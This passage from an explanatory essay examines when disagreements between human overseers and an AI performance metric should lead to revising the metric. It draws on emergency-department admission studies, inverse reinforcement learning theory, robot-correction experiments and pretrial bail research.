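# When to Widen a Performance Metric to Include What Human Overseers See

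## What it means for an overseer and a metric to disagree

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or advise on decisions usually check it in two ways. They score its outputs by a fixed rule, such as the share of its predictions that came true, and they ask people to review the outputs and change any that look wrong. Eventually a reviewer rejects an output that the rule counts as correct. The reviewer may be mistaken, the reviewer may know something that the AI system does not, or the rule may leave out something that matters. It helps to find out which before changing anything, because rewriting a sound rule to suit a mistaken reviewer builds the mistake into the system.

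In emergency medicine, for example, a doctor who sees a patient with bleeding in the stomach or bowel must decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps doctors decide by assigning 0 to 23 points based on nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. US and international guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Suppose a man scores 1 and the doctor admits him anyway. A month later he is alive and has never needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding. From the record, the score appears to have been right and the admission unnecessary.

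The score is far simpler than most AI systems, but the disagreement has the same structure. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 such patients at three hospitals. It recorded an adverse outcome if a patient needed urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was admitted within 30 days. It counted a decision as correct if the doctor hospitalised a patient who had an adverse outcome or discharged one who did not. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome. By this rule, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting all patients with a score above 1, and only those patients, would have been right 60% of the time.

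### The terms

A performance metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs or decisions into a score. In the bleeding study, the metric is the share of decisions that match the three recorded events. Despite its name, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score corresponds to the AI system rather than the metric, because it produces the advice being scored.

The target is what the metric is meant to stand for, here whether the patient needed to be in hospital. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between an outcome that experts care about but cannot observe directly and the "proxy" that stands in for it in the data. For example, cost of care is used as a proxy for medical need, and re-arrest is used as a proxy for reoffending. Accuracy on the proxy does not establish accuracy on the target, because nobody has a record of the target to check against.

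An overseer is a person who reviews an AI system's outputs and can reject or change them. An override is an overseer's decision that replaces the AI's, such as admitting the man who scored 1. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with real power over the result, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

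An oversight arrangement is the rules, roles or trained monitors that determine who checks an output and whose judgement prevails. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton described several in a 2022 post on disagreements between people and machines. A machine may rank job applicants and leave the choice to a person. Security software may block an employee's infected email regardless of what the employee thinks. A patient with a suspicious mole may get a biopsy if either the doctor or the machine suspects cancer. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises fitting the arrangement to the context and the level of risk.

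In the emergency department, the doctor can overrule the score. If the hospital let the score overrule the doctor instead, the man would go home, but nobody would know any better whether he should. That is the main reason to settle the metric before deciding whether the doctor or the score has the final say.

### Five explanations

Debevoise & Plimpton complain that regulation tends to presume the machine is wrong whenever a person disagrees with it. Presuming that the person is wrong is no safer. Sterz and colleagues review research in which people sometimes rely on automated outputs so heavily that they overlook errors, and sometimes trust the system too little and override accurate outputs.

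The same puzzle arises in court. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) examined New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge whose decisions depart from the predicted risk that a defendant will fail to appear may be predicting badly, following their own preferences, or using information missing from the data. Disagreement can also come from chance variation between reviewers or from an error by the AI.

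| Explanation | What it would mean for the man who scored 1 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI erred by the metric's own standard | His record rules this out. It would hold if he had needed urgent treatment. | Correct the AI |
| Reviewer noise: overseers vary in judging the same or equally good items | Another doctor on the same shift would have sent him home. | Average more reviews |
| Systematic mistake: an overseer repeatedly mispredicts from the information available | The doctor regularly overrates the danger in patients like him. | Train or inform the reviewer |
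| Private information: the overseer has facts that the AI lacks and that help to predict the measured outcome | The doctor noticed a sign that does raise the risk of an adverse outcome, though he escaped one. | Add inputs to the AI |
| Metric flaw: the fault lies in the score itself | The doctor had a good reason to admit him that the three recorded events do not reflect. | Revise the metric |

The easiest errors to handle are those that count as errors by the metric's own standard. *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a study of 2,305 patients in which 3% of those classed as low-risk, at a cut-off of 2 or below, later had adverse outcomes. The investigators recommended a cut-off of 1 instead, but did not change the standard for judging the cut-off.

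Reviewer noise can be large. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) compared 2,098 doctors across 105 emergency departments of the US Veterans Affairs health system. Among patients with chest pain, a doctor at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6% and a doctor at the 10th percentile of the same department admitted 32.6%, although their patients' prior health was similar. Patients of the doctors who admitted more were no less likely to die. The man's admission may therefore depend a good deal on which doctor was on duty. Doctors' habits were also stable. Those who admitted more patients for chest pain also admitted more for shortness of breath, with a correlation of 0.73. Asking the same doctor twice would therefore leave most of this variation in place, so the judgments being averaged have to come from different doctors.

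Averaging reviewers' judgments does not remove an error they all share. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors found that judges appear to respond to "noise" as if it were signal, giving weight to things that do not predict what defendants will do. Doctors with the same training might all read too much into the same harmless symptom, and a panel of ten would repeat the mistake with more confidence. Showing the doctors what happened to earlier patients is more likely to correct it.

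The man's uneventful month does not prove that his doctor made any such mistake. Suppose the doctor correctly put his risk at one in ten. Of ten patients like him, nine would come to no recorded harm, and their admissions would all count as errors. Prediction alone cannot settle whether a one-in-ten risk justifies a hospital bed, because that also depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary night in hospital.

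### Private information and unmeasured aims

Private information and an unmeasured aim are the two explanations most easily confused. An unmeasured aim is a legitimate goal that guides the overseer but is missing from the metric. Economists call this an omitted payoff. In both cases, the doctor acts on something that the Glasgow-Blatchford Score does not include.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give private information a precise form. Let X be the facts available to the algorithm, U the facts that only the expert has, Y the recorded outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction of it:

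Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = f̂(X, U) + ε₂

The two ε terms are chance variation in the outcome and in the expert's judgement. The expert adds information only if U affects both the outcome, Y, and the expert's judgement, Ŷ. An expert can meet this condition and still be less accurate than the algorithm, by using X poorly or judging inconsistently. With the bleeding patients, the doctors were less accurate overall than the simple rule of admitting those who scored above 1, yet at most values of the score their decisions still helped distinguish those who went on to have adverse outcomes from those who did not. The remedy is to add what the doctor noticed, or the doctor's judgement itself, to the algorithm's inputs.

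*Factors associated with low-acuity hospital admissions in a public safety-net setting* (Panahpour Eslami, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives a different example of an unmeasured aim, from the records of a public hospital in Seattle. The doctors who handled admission requests logged whether each patient's medical condition alone justified a bed. In 452 cases they thought it might not, and they admitted 349 of those patients anyway. They even admitted 23 of the 41 patients whose admission they rated "Definitely NOT" appropriate on medical grounds. The reasons they most often gave were a lack of social support outside hospital (35.8% of admissions), homelessness (33.0%) and substance use disorder (23.5%).

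This is hard to attribute to misjudged medical severity, because the doctors had recorded the severity as low. The study makes it plausible that an admission that looks needless by a medical metric served some other purpose. It does not establish that a hospital bed was the best response to homelessness, and its patients had many conditions besides bleeding. *Decision-Making in the Admission of Older Patients* also supports this interpretation with interviews in rural hospitals, where doctors described the medical criteria as inadequate for patients whose difficulties went beyond medicine.

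A single fact can be private information or part of an unmeasured aim, depending on why it matters. Suppose the man who scored 1 sleeps on the street. If that makes another bleed or a return to hospital more likely, it is private information about the measured outcome, and adding housing to the score's inputs will improve the advice. But the doctor may think that nobody should spend the night after a bleed on the street. Adding housing as an input would not address that concern, because an algorithm fitted to the three recorded events would use it only to predict those events, and would still recommend discharge whenever they were unlikely. The advice would change only if the metric also counted whether the patient has a safe place to recover.

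Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment they take from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. If the model forecast the three events perfectly, the doctor's private information about them would add nothing, but the objection to the pavement would be as strong as before. The test depends on the overseer being able to say what the concern is. Concerns are harder to identify from records of decisions, because an aim that has no bearing on the recorded outcome changes Ŷ in ways unrelated to Y, and in the model above it is indistinguishable from noise. There are also formal limits on how far anyone can infer aims from choices alone.

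### Flaws in both directions

A metric can be flawed because it leaves out an aim, relies on a wrong answer key, or measures an outcome that is a poor proxy for the target. Any of these flaws can make it fail good decisions or pass bad ones.

Besides leaving out where a patient sleeps, the bleeding metric can count good decisions as mistakes in at least two ways. First, it leaves out blood transfusion, which the Glasgow-Blatchford Score was built to help predict. Oner, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction*, followed 347 patients with confirmed bleeding, most of them much sicker than the man who scored 1. Doctors gave blood to 205 patients, of whom only 21 also had endoscopic treatment. The metric would class the admission of any of the other 184 as needless if the patient survived the month and needed no other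 procedure to stop the bleeding. Second, only a patient who went home can be "readmitted". If keeping the man in hospital spared him a return visit, the metric records no adverse outcome and counts the admission as a mistake.

A bad rule can also score well on the same metric. Of the cut-offs that Alur and colleagues compared, admitting only patients who score above 7 gave the highest accuracy, 79%. But that rule would send home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, whereas under clinical guidelines a decision rule should catch at least 99% of them. A doctor would be right to override it, even though doing so would lower the measured accuracy. Adding a limit on the share of missed cases would fix the metric without requiring a new outcome.

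Even the ranking of rival systems depends on which outcome the metric measures. Oner and colleagues compared six bleeding scores by the area under the curve, roughly the chance that a score ranks a patient who had the event above one who did not. AIMS65 came first for predicting death within 30 days, at 0.724, against 0.607 for Glasgow-Blatchford. Glasgow-Blatchford came first for predicting transfusion, at 0.784, against 0.645 for AIMS65.

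Flaws of this sort may not produce any overrides. Suppose the doctor had agreed with the score and sent the man home, and he had bled again in the sixth week. At day 30, the doctor's decision, the score's advice and the metric would all have agreed. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish reliability (a measure gives consistent results) from validity (it captures what it is supposed to capture). Agreement between overseer and metric is mostly evidence of reliability, and it is even weaker evidence when the two have a common source. The 30-day window in the bleeding study matches a US government programme that gives hospitals an incentive to avoid readmissions within 30 days, so doctors under that programme have reason to focus on the same 30 days that the metric covers.

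The rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence of whether a metric is sound. Coussens and Ly studied more than two million visits and could not say why some doctors admit so many more patients than others. Those doctors might be worse at telling serious cases from mild ones, less comfortable with uncertainty, willing to admit at a lower level of risk, or doubtful that the patient could get follow-up care outside the hospital. Admission might also bring benefits, such as reassurance, that death rates do not capture. Each of these explanations could produce the same hospital record, an admission with no adverse outcome, so telling them apart would take further evidence.

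## Inferring a missing consideration from human corrections

A longer record of a doctor's admissions would not show whether she is misjudging the danger or pursuing an aim that the metric leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an observer who knows what the doctor would do in every possible case could not tell from that knowledge alone.

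### Why choices alone do not reveal aims

Their proof belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do. A reward function, R, puts a number on each action in each situation according to how well it serves the person's aims. A planner, p, stands for everything that turns those aims into actions, including biases and mistakes. A policy, π, is the full list of what the person does in each situation. To explain someone's behaviour is to find a planner and a reward function that together produce their policy:

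p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R, but any R will fit, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. For example, the doctor's record is consistent with her wanting to keep every bed empty and planning so badly that she fills them. Using a result by Everitt and co-authors, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine acting on its guess about R cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

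Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R gives π, so a program for any pair that fits is almost a program for π. No fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
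2. Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than π. Perhaps the person wants nothing and acts out π anyway. Perhaps she wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and does it perfectly. Perhaps she hates whatever π prescribes and always picks the worst action available.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible pair is probably longer. It has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and where it applies. People disagree about what counts as a bias, so π does not settle those details.

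The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the fourth, citing evidence such as cultural differences in how people explain the same behaviour. They also show that some other measures of simplicity, including ones that penalise slow programs, have the same problem.

Discarding the absurd pairs by hand would still leave the mirror image of every sensible pair, in which the reward is reversed and the planner avoids reward instead of seeking it. The mirror image predicts the same behaviour and takes about as long to write down. Choosing the simpler pair therefore does not distinguish a doctor who is trying to protect her patients from one who is trying to harm them and consistently failing.

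Nobody would take that second doctor seriously, but the same ambiguity can arise between two ordinary explanations. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. Alice may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These aims are opposites, but each makes the call rational when combined with the corresponding belief. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help distinguish them, provided that she acts sensibly on what she knows. This is an assumption about her planner that her choices cannot establish.

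### Assumptions that narrow the answer

People constantly judge each other's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. Inferring aims requires some of these assumptions, but a bad one can do harm. Citing work by Milli and co-authors on obedient robots, they warn that a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

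One approach is to spell out the mistakes people are likely to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats all human error as random will infer that this person values smoking, because random error would not produce a cigarette every day. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience in which the value of a reward d days away shrinks to 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k set to 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 when the 30 days are up.

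Evans and colleagues tested the model on a simulated person who went out to eat three times. The person ended up at a doughnut shop twice and once took a long detour that avoided it to reach a vegetarian café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, despite the fewer visits, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A version of the model without the impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

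When 50 people saw the same three outings, 54% said that the person preferred the café. The margin of error of 7 percentage points weakens this support, since the true figure could be an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's guesses resemble people's, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The 0.59 depended on how much random error they assumed, and rose when they assumed less. In another experiment, they did not say whether the walker knew which restaurants were open, and both the model and the human judges rated false beliefs and plain preferences as better explanations than temptation.

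In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give that name to the general difficulty of inferring a mental state, such as a preference or a considered judgement, from behaviour that reflects it imperfectly. They imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so used to buy only small bags. The bags keep emptying, so the pantry orders bigger ones. More data on the owner's eating would improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat, but would not help it infer what the owner wants to eat.

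Expert judgments have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. An algorithm that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn from the ones they made while tired. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers of such systems typically do not collect data on how many hours each radiologist had worked.

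They suggest comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought, and surveying a small sample of people about what they want. For example, they describe an audit of Facebook in which Agan and co-authors found that the algorithm that orders users' news feeds ranked posts by friends of a different race or religion lower, even after allowing for the user's interest in the content. But when the researchers asked users which posts they would like to see, users valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. The algorithm that suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern.

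An organisation could do something similar with overrides by recording how far into a shift each one happened and asking a sample of reviewers to reconsider their decisions when rested. If a reviewer withdraws an objection on reflection, it was probably a slip. If the reviewer stands by it, it may reflect an unmeasured aim, or a false belief that the reviewer still holds when rested. This check also makes a normative assumption, that people's considered judgements are a better guide to their aims than their quick ones.

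Kleinberg and colleagues point out that reweighting the goals already in the data does not solve an inversion problem. For example, a route planner can trade speed against fuel in any proportion without accounting for scenery. Before adding anything to a metric, it would therefore help to have some sign that no reweighting of its current contents can explain what people are doing.

### Measuring how well a metric explains a correction

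Robotics researchers have built a detector for missing considerations. They study people who correct a robot arm by pushing it while it works, a physical form of override. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes an arm away from her body. The robot tracks the arm's distance from the table but not from people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it saw doctors admitting patients who had nowhere to sleep and concluded that the doctors must care more about pulse rates.

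A feature is one measurable aspect of a situation that a metric takes into account, such as distance from the table. The robot's metric is a cost, so lower is better. To score a trajectory x (the path the arm takes), the robot adds up each feature Φ along the path and multiplies it by a weight θ:

C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + …

Most methods for learning from people assume that some set of weights is correct and try to find it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, also ask whether any set of weights is correct. They start from a standard model of people as "noisily rational", meaning that a person is more likely to choose a trajectory the less it costs:

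P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′))

The sum in the denominator covers every trajectory x′ that the person could have chosen. The consistency parameter, β, measures how closely the person's choices follow the cost. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, whatever its cost. As β rises, the person becomes more likely to choose the lowest-cost trajectory. If two trajectories differ in cost by 1, a person with a β of 1 picks the lower-cost one about 2.7 times as often as the other, and a person with a β of 3 picks it about 20 times as often.

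Researchers usually fix β in advance, which means assuming how reliable people are. A robot with a fixed β has to treat every push as evidence for some set of weights, so it chooses the set that fits best, even if the fit is poor. A robot that estimates β can also conclude that the push had little to do with its cost function. When β is 0, the formula gives every trajectory the same probability whatever the weights are, so the push carries no information about the weights and the robot does not change them.

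The robot has to estimate β and the weights together because each affects the other. A slow path that hugs the table looks careless if the person values speed, and careful if the person wants the cup kept low. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot keep a degree of belief in every combination of θ and β, and update it by Bayes' rule after each trajectory:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

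Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so β can be interpreted only if the scale of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix it by requiring the weight vector to have length 1.

A low β under every weighting suggests that the robot is missing a consideration. Even a sensible push can look aimless under a poor choice of weights, but if it looks aimless under all of them, no combination of the robot's features gives the person a reason for it. If the person had a reason, it probably involves something the robot does not measure. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the push and carry on.

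### Tests with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the detector on demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Their calculations used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and a sample of 1,500 trajectories instead of every possible one.

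The detector worked as intended in two cases. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β with the correct weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the robot still found the correct weights, but the most likely β fell from about 100 to about 1. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low under every weighting.

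The method did less well when the researchers changed the starting position. Some people's paths then avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This was a missed alarm, because a known feature happened to vary with the missing one. Paths from other participants that avoided only the body still produced a low β, so varied examples helped. Bobu and colleagues expect missed alarms to be more common with richer feature sets, because at least one feature is more likely to fit any given action.

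The detector also worked poorly when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, and by its formula the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot could not clearly identify the right weights until it had all 12 demonstrations. The problem was that the robot modeled incorrectly how people would pursue the goal, not that it lacked a feature.

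Corrections made while the robot is moving need a faster method, because updating beliefs about every combination takes too long. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how much effort the person appears to have wasted:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose someone pushes the arm mostly sideways and it also drops a little. A light downward push would have lowered it just as far, so the person probably wasn't trying to lower it. The gap in effort between the two pushes is large, so β̂ is small. In recordings of 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting than when it did not (p = 0.0017).

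The researchers then ran a user study in which 12 participants corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. In some tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant worked with a robot that estimated β and one that treated every push as reliable. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046).

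But they did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning the wrong lesson but does not learn the right one. A more important limitation for human oversight is that the researchers told participants what to correct and showed them the trajectory to aim for, so the participants' goals were right by design. The results therefore bear on whether the robot can notice that it lacks a feature, but not on whether it can tell a well-founded objection from a mistaken one.

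### Teaching the missing feature

In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot goes on to ask about what it is missing. Suppose that it is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and someone pushes it aside. It has no feature for the laptop. The method then works like this:

1. The robot estimates β for the push. If β is above a chosen threshold, it adjusts its existing weights as usual.
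2. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". For each one, the person places the arm where the concern is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the concern no longer applies.
3. The robot trains a small neural network on the traces. The network becomes a new feature, which gives any position of the arm a value between 0 and 1.
4. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero.
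5. The robot returns to the original push, works out the new weight from it, and plans a new path.

Feature traces are useful because they contain many comparisons. The person does not have to assign a number to each position, only to move steadily from more of the feature to less. Every earlier position in a trace should therefore score higher than every later one. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gives 741 ordered pairs. To allow for unsteady hands, the method treats each comparison as probable rather than certain. For two positions s and s′, with feature values φ(s) and φ(s′), the probability that s ranks higher is:

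P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The traces teach the robot what "close to the laptop" means, but not how much it matters. For this reason the weight starts at zero, where the feature has no effect on the robot's behaviour. The original push then provides evidence of its importance. With costs, the update is:

new θ = old θ − α × (Φ after the push − Φ before the push)

The learning rate, α, controls how much a single correction can change the weight. Suppose closeness to the laptop totals 8 along the planned path and 3 along the path after the push. With α at 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, and the robot begins to avoid the laptop. Before it had the laptop feature, the robot might have attributed the same push to height.

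Bobu and colleagues compared learning from feature traces with learning from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature: distance from the laptop, distance from the table, or a person's sense of personal space. An expert gave one learner up to ten feature traces and the other up to ten complete demonstrations. The demonstrations contained more data, averaging 61 positions each, and the learner given demonstrations could also use the features the robot already had. The researchers then sampled 10,000 positions from across the arm's reach and checked how closely each learned reward matched the true one.

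Feature traces gave a more accurate reward than demonstrations at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Accuracy improved steadily as the expert provided more traces, but not consistently with more demonstrations. Paths planned using the trace-based rewards also scored better on the true reward (p = 0.0001). Bobu and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstration has to convey what matters and how to balance it against everything else at the same time. Traces also cover positions that no good demonstration would include, such as directly over the laptop.

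In a second study, 12 people unfamiliar with the method taught the same three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the experts' in quality than to random ones. Rewards learned from these features and an expert's corrections were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). But all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In practice, people would have to work out for themselves what had bothered them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm.

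A follow-up paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), extended the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method usually outperformed learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

A hospital could use the same idea without a robot by asking the doctor to rank some patients by how much their discharge would worry her. If people sleeping on the street rank highest and people going home to their families rank lowest, the missing feature is probably a safe place to recover. This works because the ranking provides evidence that her admission decisions do not contain. As with the robot, the method assumes that she knows what she was objecting to.

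### Consistent choices with a β of zero

A low β can easily give the impression that someone is choosing at random. Suppose that a metric assigns an expected cost to each way of handling a low-risk patient, counting both the bed and the danger of another bleed. Sending the patient home costs 0, a night of observation costs 1, and full admission costs 2. A doctor sees ten such patients and admits them all. According to the noisily rational formula, her chance of admitting any one of them is:

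P(admit) = exp(−2β) / (1 + exp(−β) + exp(−2β))

If β cannot be negative, this probability is highest at β = 0, where it equals one third. Any larger value makes the most expensive option less likely. The best-fitting β is therefore 0, which describes someone who chooses at random. But a random chooser would admit all ten patients with a probability of only (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

A second doctor who sends three patients home, observes four and admits three would also have a best-fitting β of 0. Her choices look random, while the first doctor's are about as consistent as possible. β measures how well someone's choices follow one particular metric, so β alone cannot show whether a person follows a different rule or no rule.

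For the first doctor, chance is not a credible explanation, but at least two others remain. She may have the costs wrong, perhaps because she overrates the danger of another bleed. Or she may accept the metric's costs but also care whether her patients have a safe place to recover. The table gives each of these doctors a β of 3 with respect to the costs she acts on.

| Explanation | Cost of sending home | Cost of observing | Cost of admitting | Probability of ten admissions |
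|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (β = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.000017 |
| Systematic mistake: she overrates the danger of discharge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Unmeasured aim: she adds 4 for sending a patient home to an unsafe place and 2 for doing so after one night | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.60 |

The last two rows have the same probability because the formula depends only on the differences between costs. In both, each step towards admission lowers the cost by 1. The two explanations therefore give the same probability to any series of choices among these three options, so watching a hundred more patients of the same sort would not show which is right. The row for a systematic mistake could also describe a doctor with private information that makes her higher estimate of the danger correct.

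Allowing β to be negative would not help either. The fit would keep improving as β fell, and the best explanation would be a doctor who reliably seeks the highest cost. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof includes the same case, a person who wants the opposite of what the metric rewards.

Bobu and colleagues concede that their detector cannot tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose. Their participants who lowered the cup gradually are a mild example of a wrong model, since they shared the robot's goal but pursued it in a way its formula did not account for. A doctor who consistently overrates a symptom is a more serious example, because the noisily rational formula allows for random errors but not for errors that always point in the same direction.

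Adding a feature automatically whenever β is low would therefore be risky. Suppose the doctor believes a harmless symptom is dangerous. Her β would fall below the threshold, and the hospital would ask her to rank some patients. She could rank them by that symptom as easily as another doctor could rank them by housing. The hospital would then have a well-defined new feature, give it a positive weight based on the original admissions, and build her mistake into the metric. Her choices and her ranking would both support the change because both come from the same belief. To check that belief, the hospital would need other evidence, such as the later health of patients with and without the symptom, which is the kind of evidence that econometric tests of recorded decisions use.

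## Testing recorded decisions for systematic mistakes

Courts hold a great deal of evidence of this kind. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, judges are supposed to base that decision only on a prediction of whether the defendant would miss a court date if released. Court files record the defendant's charge, age and history, the judge's decision and, after a release, whether the defendant came back. An algorithm can learn to make the same prediction from these files, so economists can compare its choices with the judges' choices in hundreds of thousands of cases. Here the judge is the overseer, the algorithm is the AI system, and the metric is the number of missed court dates at a given rate of detention.

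### Missing outcomes and missing aims

When a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn whether the defendant would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcome, or label, exists only for defendants whom a judge released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in any field that currently trusts only people to decide, where the data for testing an AI system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

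Judges see things that the files omit, so detained defendants, if released, might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar files. If a judge detained a defendant for being plainly drunk at the hearing, the defendant was probably a worse risk than his file suggests. Estimating his outcome from those of released defendants with similar files would make an algorithm that released him seem better than it is.

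Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors got around this by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York, where judges receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. The two groups of 100 should therefore be about equally risky. The algorithm then picks the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and we count them as detained. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released, and all have recorded outcomes. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose its extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

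The comparison can only test detaining more people, since nobody knows what the ten defendants the lenient judge detained would have done if released. To simulate a policy for the whole city, the researchers had to estimate some of the missing outcomes. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime, defined to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

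These gains would count for little if the judges had an unmeasured aim, or omitted payoff, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. To test for this, the researchers scored the algorithm's same decisions on other outcomes. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could deliver these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

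Re-scoring is persuasive because it does not require anyone to know how much judges care about each outcome. Suppose a judge wants to minimise some mixture of harms:

total harm = w₁ × missed court dates + w₂ × violent crimes + w₃ × racial disparity

If all three harms fall, their weighted total falls too, even if judges disagree about the weights, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. A judge who cares only about these three harms would therefore have to prefer the algorithm's decisions.

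The argument fails if the judge cares about something the researchers did not score. Court files may not show whether a defendant would lose a job if jailed, whether a child depends on them, or whether a victim feels safe. Some aims are also hard to express as outcomes. A judge may think a teenager deserves a second chance even if they are likely to waste it, and no later event in the file would show whether that was right. Similarly, a hospital could re-score its emergency department's admission rule on blood transfusions, which it records, but not on whether patients had a safe place to sleep, unless somebody had written that down.

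Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out another limitation. The comparison pools the judges. It is evidence that they predict badly only if they all have the same preferences and the same private information, and if their preferences do not vary from one defendant to another.

### A test that leaves preferences open

Rambachan's test examines one judge at a time. It allows for any private information she might have and a wide range of preferences. She fails only if no combination of these, together with accurate beliefs about risk, could have produced her decisions.

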